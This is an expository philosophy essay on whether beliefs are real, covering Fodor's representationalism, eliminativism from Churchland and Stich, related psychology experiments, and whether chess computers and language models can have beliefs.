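# Whether beliefs are real, and whether machines can have them

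## Beliefs, belief attributions and what realism about them claims

A belief is the attitude a person has when they take something to be true. The encyclopedia article *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) gives as examples the beliefs that 2 + 2 = 4 and that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey. Used this way, the word does not imply doubt or deliberation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), many beliefs in this sense are mundane, such as the belief that there is a coffee mug on the desk, and a person has only a few of them in mind at any one time. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a belief and whether beliefs are real.

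The dispute starts from ordinary statements. The philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko describes a man called Smith, who runs only Linux on his computers, talks at length about its superiority to other operating systems and keeps nagging people to switch. Anyone who knows Smith will say that he believes that Linux is the best operating system. People talk about machines in a similar way. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Dennett (1981) describes a chess computer that will not take a knight because, as its opponent might put it, the computer knows that the capture would lead to the loss of its rook. On the usual view, knowing something includes believing it, so both remarks are belief attributions, which are statements that someone or something believes that p, where p stands for any claim that can be true or false.

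The claim that Smith has this belief might be true because of something in his head, a stored state about Linux that helps cause the installing and nagging. It might instead be true because of his conduct, together with what he would do and feel in other circumstances, or because it is the best way for people who deal with him to make sense of him. Or it might be a handy way of talking that is strictly false. The chess computer is a harder case. Its program contains a procedure for searching through possible moves and a way of scoring the resulting positions, but it is not obvious whether that amounts to believing anything about a rook, or whether the inside of the machine is even the right place to look.

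### Propositional attitudes and folk psychology

Belief is one of the mental states that philosophers call propositional attitudes. A proposition is what a sentence expresses. For example, "snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. If one person hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life, another doubts it and a third fears it, they have different attitudes to the same proposition. That proposition is the content of their attitudes. The content of a belief is how the world would have to be for the belief to be true.

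Desires also have content, but they relate to the world differently than beliefs do. If Lena believes that Poland will qualify for the World Cup and Poland fails, she has made a mistake. If she only wanted Poland to qualify, she is disappointed but not mistaken. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. Intentions are closer to action than desires are. A person can want to spend the same evening at the cinema and at home, but cannot sensibly intend both, because intending to do something means having settled on doing it. Someone who wants an outcome, believes that an action would bring it about, and has no overriding contrary desire will typically form an intention to take that action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this among the typical causal roles of belief.

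Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting what people do by their beliefs, desires and intentions. *What is folk psychology?* (Stich and Ravenscroft, 1994) gives these examples: Anna is looking through the peephole because she thinks someone is knocking, and Henry VIII divorced Catherine of Aragon because he wanted a male heir. Stich and Ravenscroft include several abilities in folk psychology. People describe one another in these terms, explain actions by them, and predict what others will do, usually correctly. They can also anticipate behavior without saying anything, as when an umpire sees a furious manager coming and retreats. And they agree with generalizations, such as that someone who believes that all scorpions are poisonous, and learns that Henry's pet is a scorpion, will typically come to believe that the pet is poisonous. Stich and Ravenscroft warn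 that some writers use "folk psychology" to mean a theory that people carry in their heads, mostly without knowing it, while others mean the theory implicit in what people say about minds. The choice matters to anyone who wants to call folk psychology false, because a mere skill contains no claims that could be false.

Philosophers also distinguish standing, or dispositional, beliefs from occurrent ones. Even while he is asleep, Smith has the standing belief that Linux is the best operating system. The belief is occurrent when the thought comes to mind.

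### Independence from attributors

Realism about a subject usually combines existence with independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on realism gives the general formula that the things in question exist, and have the properties they have, independently of anyone's beliefs, linguistic practices or conceptual schemes. This works well enough for mountains but fails for beliefs, because beliefs can't exist without minds. Realism about belief would therefore be false before any investigation of believers. *Realism About Cognitive Science (2015)*, the abstract of a lecture, starts from this puzzle, and the philosopher McGinn makes the same objection to defining realism as mind-independence in *The Meaning of Realism*.

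A narrower kind of independence avoids this problem. Smith's belief trivially depends on Smith's mind, but whether it also depends on anyone's saying or thinking that Smith has it is a separate question. Attribution-independence is the claim that whether someone believes that p does not depend on anyone's attributing that belief to them. "Anyone" includes the believer, who may never have thought about what he believes.

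Recessions, money and prime ministers all depend on minds, but they differ in how they depend on people's attitudes towards them. A recession consists of what people with minds do, but Khalidi (2015) observes in *Three Kinds of Social Kinds* that it can exist without anybody having any attitude towards recessions. Money requires people to have attitudes towards money, though not towards every banknote. A particular person is prime minister only if people have the right attitudes towards that person. Those who accept attribution-independence think that believing is like a recession in this respect, while those who reject it think that believing is more like being prime minister.

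Dennett described two opposing pictures of belief, both of which have some appeal. On the first, having a belief is like having a virus, an objective internal matter about which observers can make good guesses. On this view, either Smith believes there is milk in the fridge or he does not, and the state of his brain must determine which. On the second, having a belief is like having style or talent, and whether someone has a belief depends partly on the interests of the person asking. Dennett thought it a mistake to suppose that one must choose between them.

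According to attribution-independence, having a belief does not consist, even partly, in someone's attributing it. Attributions can still cause beliefs. A teacher who keeps telling a pupil "you believe you can do this" may bring the pupil to believe it, and the belief can survive after the teacher has forgotten the matter. Possible attributions also differ from actual ones. It may be true of a hermit that any competent interpreter would credit her with the belief that winter is coming, although no interpreter has ever met her. A view that ties belief to what an interpreter could correctly say can therefore allow that she has the belief before anyone attributes it to her.

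### Four things that "beliefs are real" can mean

People who affirm or deny that beliefs are real often have different claims in mind. At least four need separating:

1. Some belief attributions are true.
2. Their truth does not depend on anyone's making them.
3. Beliefs cause behaviour, and do so in virtue of their content.
4. Those who believe that p form a natural kind.

The claim that some belief attributions are true is modest. If Smith meets the standards people ordinarily use to judge that someone favours Linux, then it is true that he believes Linux is best, and so there is at least one belief. The weakest form of realism about belief adds only attribution-independence, meaning that some attributions are true because of facts about the believer, regardless of who, if anyone, makes them. Stronger forms add the claims about causation and natural kinds.

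The causal claim about belief is that beliefs cause actions "in virtue of their content". On this view, Smith puts Linux on his new laptop because his belief represents Linux as the best system, and not merely because a brain state that happens to have that content moves his fingers. By contrast, if a shouted warning brings down loose snow, it does so because it is loud, and it would have had the same effect if the words had meant something else.

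A natural kind is a class whose members have enough in common that we can generalize from some of them to the rest. Gold is a standard example because every pure sample has the same melting point. Things that weigh more than a kilogram also form a class, but studying ten of them reveals almost nothing about an eleventh. Philosophers disagree about what unites the members of a natural kind. Zawidzki reviews the main accounts in *Unreal Beliefs* (2025), a journal issue on Posłajko's book of the same name. Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke looked for a hidden structure common to all the members. Richard Boyd required a cluster of properties that some mechanism keeps together, as natural selection does for a species. Khalidi requires no mechanism, only robust and surprising generalizations.

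On the more liberal accounts, members of a kind need not be alike inside. Curry, in the same issue, gives the example of poison. Poisonous substances look like a jumble to a chemist, but a doctor or an assassin can generalize about them because they all harm organisms.

Someone can accept that belief attributions are true but deny that they pick out a natural kind. In another of Curry's examples, Jan and Lena both think that Poland will qualify for the World Cup. Suppose that Jan has watched every match and could defend the forecast at length, with figures, while Lena once heard a colleague say it and would repeat it if asked. Both attributions are true, yet a psychologist who had studied Jan's memory, reasoning and betting might be able to predict very little about Lena beyond her answer to that one question. If believers are generally like this, "believes that Poland will qualify" is like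 "is a chair", which is true of many objects even though there is no science of chairs. Posłajko holds roughly this view, though he has his own criterion of what counts as real. A strong realist would reply that Jan and Lena share an important inner state with the same content, however much else differs. A wider question is whether belief in general, as opposed to the belief that p, is a natural kind distinct from, say, imagining or supposing.

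Other positions also accept some of these claims without the rest. Horowitz argues that folk psychology tracks inner states that cause behaviour and make people objectively similar, but denies that any of these states has content. Mölder points out that a philosopher could take belief to be a natural kind and still hold that everyday talk of belief serves mainly to evaluate and regulate people, and only in small part to describe them.

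### How the debate faded and revived

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) arranged five philosophers, including himself, on a scale of realism about beliefs. Jerry Fodor, at one end, took beliefs to be structures in the brain. Donald Davidson's realism was weaker, and Dennett called his own "mild"; both looked for belief in patterns that an interpreter can discern in behaviour. Richard Rorty thought the pattern was only in the eyes of the beholders, and Paul Churchland denied that beliefs are real at all. Posłajko reduces the scale to three positions: Fodor's strong realism, the moderate realism of Davidson and Dennett, and Churchland's eliminativism.

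By the mid-1990s, the argument over whether beliefs are real had largely died down. As Zawidzki explains it, philosophers found scepticism about belief incredible, and its defenders seemed to hold the incoherent belief that there are no beliefs. With no serious opponents left, realists had little need to defend their view. Some of the interest also moved to the related question of whether the representations that cognitive scientists posit are real.

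The revival came with milder forms of doubt. Machcewicz-Grad and Tarnowski, the editors of *Unreal Beliefs*, write that present-day sceptics tend to either treat talk of belief as a useful fiction or accept that beliefs exist but deny that they are a deep part of the mind's architecture. Artificial intelligence has also supplied new cases. Schwitzgebel, writing in the same issue, thinks that if behaviour is what matters, robots and language models may soon have beliefs, and perhaps already do.

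### Neural networks and language models

Programmers could write a chess computer's rules by hand. A language model is instead a neural network, and several arguments about whether it has beliefs depend on how neural networks work.

A neural network consists of simple units with connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that fixes how strongly one unit affects another. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and puts the sum through a simple function. The outcome is the unit's activation:

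activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, and b is the unit's own constant. A common choice for f leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With inputs 1 and 0.5, weights 2 and −1, and b at zero, the activation is 1.5. Changing the weight of 2 to −2 reduces the activation to zero. Units are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, and a large network has many billions of weights. Philosophers and psychologists were discussing small networks of this kind as models of human thought, under the name connectionism, long before there were chatbots.

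The weights start out random, and a training program adjusts them. It runs the network on an example, measures the error in the output, and calculates for each weight whether a slight increase or decrease would make the error smaller. Then it changes all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process on more examples an enormous number of times. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

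A language model learns in this way from text, by predicting what comes next. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The network then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The error on each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that followed. If the text is "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" and the network gave "Warsaw" a probability of 0.2, the error is about 1.6 (with natural logarithms); at 0.8 it is about 0.2. To produce text, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the network on the longer text. Developers usually train the model further to act as an assistant, using sample answers, ratings of its answers by people or other models, and tasks whose results a computer can check.

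Suppose an assistant of this kind recommends Linux whenever anyone asks, and a user says that the assistant believes Linux is the best operating system. Between conversations, the network has weights but no activations. So if the model has standing beliefs, as Smith does in his sleep, they must involve the weights or what the weights dispose the model to do, while an occurrent belief would involve the activations of the moment. No programmer has entered "Linux is the best operating system" in the network the way someone enters a number in a spreadsheet cell, where anyone can look it up. Many of the weights that help produce the recommendation also help produce sentences about unrelated topics, such as garden snails. The training text contains praise of both Linux and its rivals, and a network that predicts such text well has to be able to continue both.

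## The view that beliefs are inner states that cause behaviour

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the boldest defence of realism about belief, in *The Language of Thought* (1975) and *Psychosemantics* (1987). According to Fodor, Smith has a state in his head that means Linux is the best operating system. This state helps cause the installing and the nagging, and does so because of what it means. On views of this type, called representationalism, to believe that p is to have an inner state that represents p and plays the causal role of a belief. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, call representationalism arguably the orthodoxy in the philosophy of cognitive science. They defend it partly with experiments from social psychology, a field that Fodor and his allies had mostly overlooked.

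### The belief box and the language of thought

On Fodor's theory, someone who believes that it will rain has an inner representation that means that it will rain, and this representation plays a particular part in their mental life. If they hope for rain instead, the same representation plays a different part. Philosophers often picture these parts as boxes. A representation in the "belief box" serves as a premise in reasoning and guides action, while the same representation in the "desire box" sets a goal. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum caution that the belief box stands for a way of using a representation, not a place in the brain, and that a person's beliefs could be held in many separate stores.

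On this theory, thinking is a causal process in which some representations bring about others. Fodor argued that the representations must therefore be built like sentences, out of parts that recur and combine by rules. He called this system the language of thought, and he credited infants and animals with it too, so it is not a natural language like English. One of his reasons was that an animal deciding between two actions has to compare the results of things it has not done, so it needs some way to represent situations that do not exist. Another was that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think others related to it. Anyone who can think that the tiger sees the mouse can also think that the mouse sees the tiger, as we should expect if the two thoughts have the same parts in a different order.

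The main attraction of the theory is its account of reasoning. Suppose that Smith unpacks a second-hand laptop. His belief box already contains this sentence (philosophers write mental sentences in capitals):

1. IF THE LAPTOP RUNS WINDOWS THEN THE LAPTOP NEEDS LINUX

He switches the laptop on, and perception adds another:

2. THE LAPTOP RUNS WINDOWS

A mechanism in Smith's head now finds a sentence that begins with IF. It compares the string between IF and THEN with the other sentences in the box, symbol by symbol, until it gets a match with sentence 2. Then it copies whatever follows THEN into the box as a new sentence:

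3. THE LAPTOP NEEDS LINUX

None of these operations depends on what the words mean. The mechanism responds to their shapes, much as a lock responds to the shape of a key, and it would treat IF BLIP THEN BLOP the same way. Yet sentence 3 is true whenever sentences 1 and 2 are, so the two sentences that cause it also entail it. Sentence 3 then combines with a sentence in the desire box to make Smith look for a USB stick.

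Fodor credited the idea to Alan Turing and thought it solved an old puzzle about how reasons can cause bodily movement. A computer is a physical device that handles symbols by their shape, and a programmer can make that handling respect what the symbols mean. Smith does not need to store the rule of inference as another belief, because the rule can be the way the mechanism works. If the rule were only another sentence in the box, some further mechanism would have to apply it.

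### The success argument

So far this shows only that beliefs could be inner causes. To show that they are, Fodor pointed to how well people predict one another. In one of his examples, a stranger phones from Arizona and invites him to lecture there next Tuesday. Fodor accepts and names his flight. Days later and thousands of miles away, the stranger is there to meet him when he gets off the plane. Anyone can predict that meeting from what the two men want and believe, though nobody could have predicted it from the physics of their bodies.

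Posłajko sets out the argument as follows:

1. Folk psychology is extremely successful at prediction.
2. Beliefs are among the things that folk psychology posits.
3. The things that extremely successful theories posit are real.
4. So beliefs are real.

The third premise is the usual reason for believing in things that nobody can see, such as electrons. Posłajko attacks the first premise. He grants that people predict each other remarkably well, but doubts that they do it by applying a theory. They may be using a practical skill, and the theory about inner causes may be a story that they or philosophers tell about that skill afterwards.

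Horowitz, in *Posłajko on Belief Similarities and Belief Causation*, thinks this misses the point. People predict behaviour by attributing beliefs, whether or not we call that using a theory, and we still need to explain why such attributions work. Horowitz's own objection is to the third premise. Philosophers of science such as Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos hold that a theory's success supports only the parts of it that do the explaining and predicting. An attribution of belief has several parts: it credits the person with a type of attitude, a content, and, because the content has a logical form, a state of that form. Horowitz argues that the form is enough to explain and predict behaviour. In Smith's case, the mechanism derives the third sentence from the first two by their shapes alone, so his behaviour would be just as predictable if the sentences meant nothing.

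Horowitz explains behaviour by the structure of inner states rather than by their content or by brain chemistry. A person can stop a cab with a wave or a whistle, and predictions about stopping cabs hold across such physically different movements, so the explanation has to be more abstract than physics. Structure is abstract enough, and appealing to it requires fewer assumptions than appealing to content. Horowitz concludes that the success of folk psychology is good evidence for inner states with a sentence-like structure, but no evidence that they mean anything. He also defends a stronger thesis, which he calls intentional anti-realism, that no concrete thing has or could have content.

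The objection is strong because it relies on the mechanism that Fodor himself proposed. It is less convincing about perception and movement, which connect the sentences with the world. The caller in Arizona expected Fodor at a particular airport, and the shape of a sentence can be used to predict his arrival there only if something connects that shape with that airport. Horowitz could reply that perception and movement make the connection through ordinary causes, without meaning. But some realists think that meaning an airport just is having the right causal connections with it. Whether Horowitz's reply succeeds therefore depends partly on whether anyone can explain meaning in causal terms.

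Posłajko has a different worry about Horowitz's proposal. He accepts that inner states cause behaviour and leaves it to science to determine whether they have a syntax, but he doubts that their syntax would match that of the sentences people use to attribute beliefs. A match would require a kind of pre-established harmony between English grammar and the brain, and he sees no evidence for it. The evidence from prediction shows that attributions work, but not how closely they copy the inner states, so it does not settle the question.

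### What gives an inner state its content

Fodor agreed that a realist must explain how mental states have content. Meaning is not one of the basic properties in physics, so if a state in Smith's head is about Linux, something that is not itself mental or meaningful must make it so. Philosophers call this project naturalizing content.

Causal and informational accounts begin from cases like smoke, which carries information about fire because fire causes it. Fred Dretske developed this idea. In the simplest version, a mental symbol means *horse* if horses cause it to occur. The standard difficulty is explaining error. On a dark night, a cow in a field may cause someone to think HORSE. The thought is mistaken, but if the symbol means whatever causes it, then it means *horse or cow on a dark night*, and the thought is true.

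Fodor's solution was to rank the causes. Cows cause HORSE only because horses do. If horses stopped causing the symbol, cows would stop too, but horses would still cause it if cows stopped. The symbol means the thing that the other causes depend on. Critics ask what could explain this dependence other than the symbol already meaning *horse*. They also point out that horses cause the symbol through their appearance. The link with horses seems to depend on the link with a horse-like appearance, so the ranking may imply that the symbol means the appearance rather than the animal.

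Accounts based on biological function, of which Ruth Millikan's is the best known, handle error better. A heart that fails to pump still has the function of pumping, because pumping is what earlier hearts did that helped their owners survive. Similarly, an inner state can have the function of guiding an animal to a certain kind of thing and fail on a given occasion. But an inner state's function can leave its content indeterminate. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, which in its ancestors' ponds were mostly flies, which were also food. The state in its brain could mean *fly*, *food* or *small dark moving thing*, because all three fit the history of natural selection favouring frogs that snapped. Millikan would choose *food*, because nourishment explains the survival, while others prefer *small dark moving thing*, because that is what the frog's eye detects. Beliefs about Linux have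 no evolutionary history of their own, so the account has to explain them through learning or the combination of simpler contents.

Even a successful account would leave a problem for the claim that beliefs cause behaviour because of their content. Posłajko argues that if content depends partly on history, it has no causal effect on behaviour. Smith might have a double whose brain is in the same state but who learned his concepts differently, so that his beliefs differ in content from Smith's. Both men read the same fake report, change their minds and make the same movements. The report changed their brains but not their pasts, so Posłajko concludes that the men's inner states caused their movements without the content of those states playing a part.

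Horowitz accepts that, on these assumptions, content plays no part in causing behaviour, but thinks whether to call the inner state "the belief" is a choice of words. A sunburn counts as a sunburn only because the sun produced it, and it still makes the skin peel. Beliefs might likewise be inner causes that people sort by their origins. This is a fair defence of the claim that beliefs cause behaviour, but it gives up the claim Fodor cared about most, that they do so because of what they mean.

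### Kozak's argument from norms of rationality

A different argument for inner causes starts from the fact that people can learn to reason better. In *Why Should We Be Realists About Beliefs?*, Kozak borrows a premise from the psychologist Wilhelm Wundt that rules about what people ought to do must rest on facts about what they can do. A law that required everyone to travel faster than light, for example, would bind nobody. Kozak argues that rules of logic do apply to people, so these rules must somehow be able to affect how people think.

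Kozak illustrates this with the psychologist Peter Wason's card task. Four cards, each with a number on one side and a colour on the other, show 3, 8, blue and red. The subject has to say which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with an even number is blue on its other side. The answer is the 8 and the red card, since only an even number with a colour other than blue would break the rule. Fewer than 10% of subjects in the original study got it right, but Kozak's point is that some did, and that people can find the answer by using logic.

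Such a person accepts that if a card is even then its other side is blue, and that this card's other side is not blue, and then comes to accept that the card is not even. Unless something supernatural happens between these steps, the earlier acceptances must help to cause the later one. To accept a claim is to believe it, so beliefs are causes. They must also keep the same content over time, or we could not say whether anyone had followed a rule. Kozak concludes that we should accept that beliefs have these properties because our best theories of reasoning need them to, much as W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam argued that we should accept numbers because physics needs them.

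Posłajko replies that a norm can be in force, in the sense that people judge one another by it, even if nobody decides to follow it. Few English speakers ever decided to obey the rules of English, but others still correct their mistakes. Similarly, people may pick up ways of reasoning, and improve them in response to criticism, through processes that involve no beliefs about logic. Posłajko adds that it is unclear whether anyone could adopt a logic on purpose, because doing so would seem to require some logic already. He admits that it may be a serious drawback to deny that people can intentionally adopt norms of rationality.

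Posłajko's reply works best against the idea that a person must believe the rule, since the mechanism that led Smith from two sentences to a third did not contain its rule as a belief. But Kozak's argument does not need that idea. However Smith learned to reason, he looked for a USB stick because he believed the laptop ran Windows, and something in him must have connected what he saw on the screen to his search. Posłajko would agree that an inner state did this, but deny that it did so as a state with content. The argument therefore gives good support to inner causes but does not answer Horowitz's doubt about meaning. It also does not favour Fodor in particular, since Kozak thinks that dispositions could have the causal powers his argument needs.

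### The case from psychology

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that experiments favour the view that beliefs are sentence-like over the view that they are merely dispositions to behave. In a 1956 study by Jerome Bruner and colleagues, people sorting playing cards were much faster and made fewer errors when asked to pick out the spades and clubs than when asked to pick out the non-diamonds and non-hearts, though both instructions describe the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain the difference by the form of the subjects' beliefs about their task. People given the second instruction have a belief that contains negations, and they must translate SPADE into NON-DIAMOND AND NON-HEART before they can use it. The result shows that the form of a representation affects behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the representation belongs to a language of thought, since the subjects could have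 been repeating the English instruction to themselves.

Work on unconscious inference comes closer to Fodor's picture. Carlo Reverberi and colleagues showed people sentences such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8", and then flashed a 3 too briefly for them to notice it. This made them quicker to respond to an 8, but flashing an 8 did not make them quicker to respond to a 3. The effect followed the direction of the logic, as it would if a mechanism were detecting the form "if p then q" and supplying q. If the sentence had merely linked the two numerals in memory, we might expect the effect to run both ways.

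Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also want to show that beliefs obey psychological laws of their own, which nobody could discover from everyday talk about belief. Their main example is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding inconsistent beliefs. In 1959, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people turn knobs, a deliberately dull task, and then asked them to tell the next subjects that it was fun. People paid $1 for this lie later rated the task as more enjoyable than people paid $20 did. According to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, $20 was a good enough reason to lie, but lying for $1 conflicted with people's belief that they were good. Without noticing, they resolved the conflict by coming to believe that the task had been fun.

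Later evidence has weakened this part of the case. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested 4,898 people in 39 laboratories for *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. They used a later version of the design, in which people write an essay against their own opinion and the experimenters vary how free the writers feel to refuse. Dissonance theory predicts that those who feel free will shift their opinion more, because they have no excuse for what they wrote, but the researchers found no significant difference. People who argued against their own view did end up with different attitudes from people who wrote a neutral essay, so something changed their minds, though not necessarily dissonance.

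Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also cite *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book about a flying-saucer group, to support the claim that strong believers become more convinced when they meet contrary evidence. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, disputes the book's story, reporting that when neither the flood nor the saucers came, the leader took back the prophecy and the group broke up and stopped trying to win converts. Representationalists need some laws of belief, though not these particular ones, if belief is to be a natural kind that psychologists can study. The experiments on the form of representations are at present a safer basis for them than those on dissonance.

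It is also hard to say which beliefs a person has stored. Someone who knows that there are eight planets also seems to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than 127, and so on without end. Schwitzgebel's *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023) calls this the problem of tacit belief and counts it against representationalism. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that a person stores some of these claims and works out the rest when they come up. The difference should be measurable, because retrieving a stored claim takes less time, other things being equal, than inferring a new one.

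Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum treat inconsistency in a similar way. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran east–west, that the railroad ran north–south, and that the two were parallel. They suggest that he kept these beliefs in separate stores and did not consult them together. They accept that, if they are right, everyday yes-or-no attributions of belief will often be wrong. Their view is therefore a very strong form of attribution-independence, since everyone who knows a person, and the person too, could be mistaken about what that person believes. Schwitzgebel replies that the inner machinery may explain the patterns in what people do and feel without itself being belief.

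### What a machine would need

On this view, having beliefs does not require a brain. Fodor thought that the same belief could occur in different materials, just as the same program can run on different hardware. A machine could therefore have beliefs if it had inner states with the right content and causal role, but behaving as if it had beliefs would not be enough.

Suppose that the chess computer that will not capture the knight builds a record, as it searches, of the position after the capture, with its rook gone. The record's low score makes the computer reject the move. This record is at least a candidate for the belief that the capture would lose the rook, though a theory of content would have to say whether it is about a rook for the machine or only for its programmers. Now suppose that a second computer looks up each move in a gigantic table that human experts filled in beforehand.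 It does not capture the knight either, and an opponent could not tell the two computers apart. But nothing inside the second computer represents the loss of a rook, so a representationalist would say it has no such belief. Posłajko remarks that representationalists can easily deny that a convincing machine believes anything, because they can appeal to its inner workings.

To find out whether the assistant that recommends Linux to everyone believes what it writes, a representationalist would likewise look among its weights and activations for a state that means that Linux is the best operating system. That state would have to help produce the recommendation and combine with other states, for example when a user mentions a program that runs only on Windows. Some philosophers argue that neural networks do not have separate states of this kind, and researchers have started to search language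 models for them. On Fodor's view, if the assistant has no such state, it does not believe that Linux is best, even if it argues well for Linux.

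## The view that there are no beliefs

According to eliminative materialism, folk psychology is a false theory and beliefs do not exist. Suppose Smith installs Linux, praises it and nags his friends about it. Something in his brain makes him do this, but on this view it is not a belief that Linux is the best operating system.

If there are no beliefs, much else that we say about people is false. Stich and Ravenscroft give the example of historians who ask whether Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation because he wanted to abolish slavery or because he thought it would weaken the Confederacy. If there are no wants and no thoughts, both answers are wrong. A therapist also could not help a patient by removing an irrational belief. Eliminativists accept that people have complicated inner states that produce their behaviour, but they deny that any of these states is enough like a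 belief to count as one.

### From Quine to Stich

In 1956, the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars imagined people whose language describes only public objects and behaviour. One of them, a genius called Jones, proposes that his neighbours act intelligently even when silent because they are talking inwardly. He teaches them this theory, and in time they learn to report their own inner speech without first observing their behaviour. Sellars thought the theory was correct. But Stich and Ravenscroft point out that if talk about thoughts depends on a theory like this, the theory might be wrong, and then every sincere report of a thought would be false.

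According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, the basic idea of eliminative materialism goes back at least to C. D. Broad, who considered and rejected it in 1925, but its main roots lie in the work of Sellars and a few other mid-twentieth-century philosophers. In 1960, W. V. Quine asked, "The bodily states exist anyway; why add the others?" He doubted, though, that dropping mental states really differed from identifying them with bodily ones. Paul Feyerabend argued in 1963 that ordinary mental concepts are concepts of something non-physical, so if materialism is true, nothing fits them. In a 1965 paper, Richard Rorty wrote both that sensations do not exist and that they are nothing but brain processes. William Lycan and George Pappas objected that he could not hold both, since if sensations are brain processes, then sensations exist.

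Later eliminativists shifted their focus from sensations to beliefs and desires, whose existence they denied. The two works that shaped the debate were a 1981 paper by Paul Churchland and a 1983 book by Stephen Stich, *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*.

### Churchland's argument

Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, argued roughly as follows:

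1. Folk psychology is an empirical theory, and beliefs are among the things it posits.
2. It is a bad theory. It leaves much of mental life unexplained, has hardly improved in over two thousand years, and does not fit with the rest of science.
3. The things that such theories posit do not exist.
4. So there are probably no beliefs.

To support the first step, Churchland compared folk psychology with physics. It is a law of physics that anything with mass *m* that is subject to a net force *f* accelerates at *f/m*. Folk psychology has laws of the same form:

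- Anyone who fears that p wants it not to be the case that p.
- Anyone who believes that p, and believes that if p then q, will believe that q, barring confusion or distraction.

The laws of folk psychology hold for any propositions and rely on relations between them, such as entailment, just as a law of physics holds for any numbers and relies on a relation between them. Churchland thought this removed the mystery of how mental states can have content, since "believes that p" uses a proposition to describe someone much as "has a mass of 5 kg" uses a number to describe a stone.

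Some philosophers reply that folk psychology is not a theory. On one such account, people predict what others will do by imagining themselves in the same position and seeing what they would decide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this reply matters less than it seems to, because eliminativists need only claim that our concept of belief sets conditions on what counts as a belief and that nothing meets them. The fact that no one uses cherubs in a theory, for example, is no reason to think they exist.

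For the second step, Churchland listed things that folk psychology does not explain, including mental illness, creative imagination, differences in intelligence, the purpose of sleep, perceptual illusions, the speed of memory, and the ability to catch a fly ball on the run or "hit a moving car with a snowball". He thought learning was an especially hard case. If learning consists of forming and storing beliefs, an infant cannot learn how to do this, because it would already need the ability in order to learn. Fodor avoids this problem by holding that infants are born with a language of thought.

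Churchland also thought that folk psychology had been retreating throughout its history. People used to explain the wind by its anger and the moon by its jealousy, and now apply such explanations literally only to humans and other higher animals. Even there, he wrote, we are "negligibly better at explaining human behavior in its terms than was Sophocles". Meanwhile, he argued, physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience were merging into a single account of human beings that has no place for beliefs.

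Some of these complaints are weaker than others. As Terence Horgan and James Woodward replied, a theory can be true without explaining everything. An account of how a fielder gets to the right spot is compatible with the claim that he is running because he wants to catch the ball. The charge of stagnation also leaves out scientific psychology. Whatever the experiments on unconscious inference and cognitive dissonance show, they came from questions about belief that Sophocles never asked. Churchland claimed only that the failures make folk psychology a "serious candidate for outright elimination".

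The poor fit between beliefs and neuroscience is a more serious problem. Functionalists reply that we should not expect a close fit. They define mental states, including beliefs, by their causal roles and not by what they are made of, so in their view looking for beliefs among neurons is like looking for a word processor among transistors.

Churchland answered with an analogy to alchemy. Some alchemists held that metals shine and melt because they contain a spirit called mercury. Suppose an alchemist had responded to atomic chemistry by saying that being "ensouled by mercury" is just a functional state, the disposition to reflect light, melt when heated and unite with other matter in the same state. No discovery about atoms could then refute alchemy. This defence would have worked for almost any bad theory, so Churchland called it a "smokescreen for the preservation of error and confusion".

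The alchemist story shows that a functional definition can protect a bad theory from refutation. But the clever alchemist's statements about metals would be true, because metals do shine and melt. The problem is that these statements sort substances in a way that explains little. If the same is true of statements about belief, we should doubt that belief is a useful kind for science, but we would not yet have a reason to deny that Smith has a belief.

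### Stich's argument from similarity

Stich's case against belief started from what people do when they attribute beliefs. In *A Content Theory of Belief*, a chapter of his 1983 book, he proposed that we describe someone else's belief by relating it to one we might have ourselves. When a colleague says that Smith believes Linux is the best operating system, she picks out the state that would play the central part in causing her own words if she sincerely said "Linux is the best operating system", and attributes a state of that sort to Smith.

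According to Stich, the two states need not match exactly but only have to be similar enough. They may interact with other mental states in similar ways, occur among similar beliefs, or concern the same people and things. His best-known example is Mrs T, an elderly woman with severe memory loss. She could still say that President McKinley had been assassinated, but she did not know whether he was dead or what an assassination was. It is hard to say whether she believed that McKinley was assassinated, because she had lost nearly all the beliefs that would normally accompany that one.

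How much similarity is enough depends on the purpose of the conversation. Suppose Smith's six-year-old daughter says that Linux is the best operating system. It is natural to say that she believes this if the family is discussing which laptop she will ask for, but that she does not if they are discussing what she understands about computers, even though nothing about her has changed.

In *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, a paper reprinted in 2011, Stich described talk of what people believe as "projective, context sensitive, observer relative", and he thought this made it unfit for science. The more someone differs from us, the less well our sentences capture their state of mind. A psychology that classified states by content would therefore have trouble with very young children and some people who are mentally ill, even though their minds may follow perfectly good laws. Stich wanted psychologists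 to classify inner states by their form and causal role instead.

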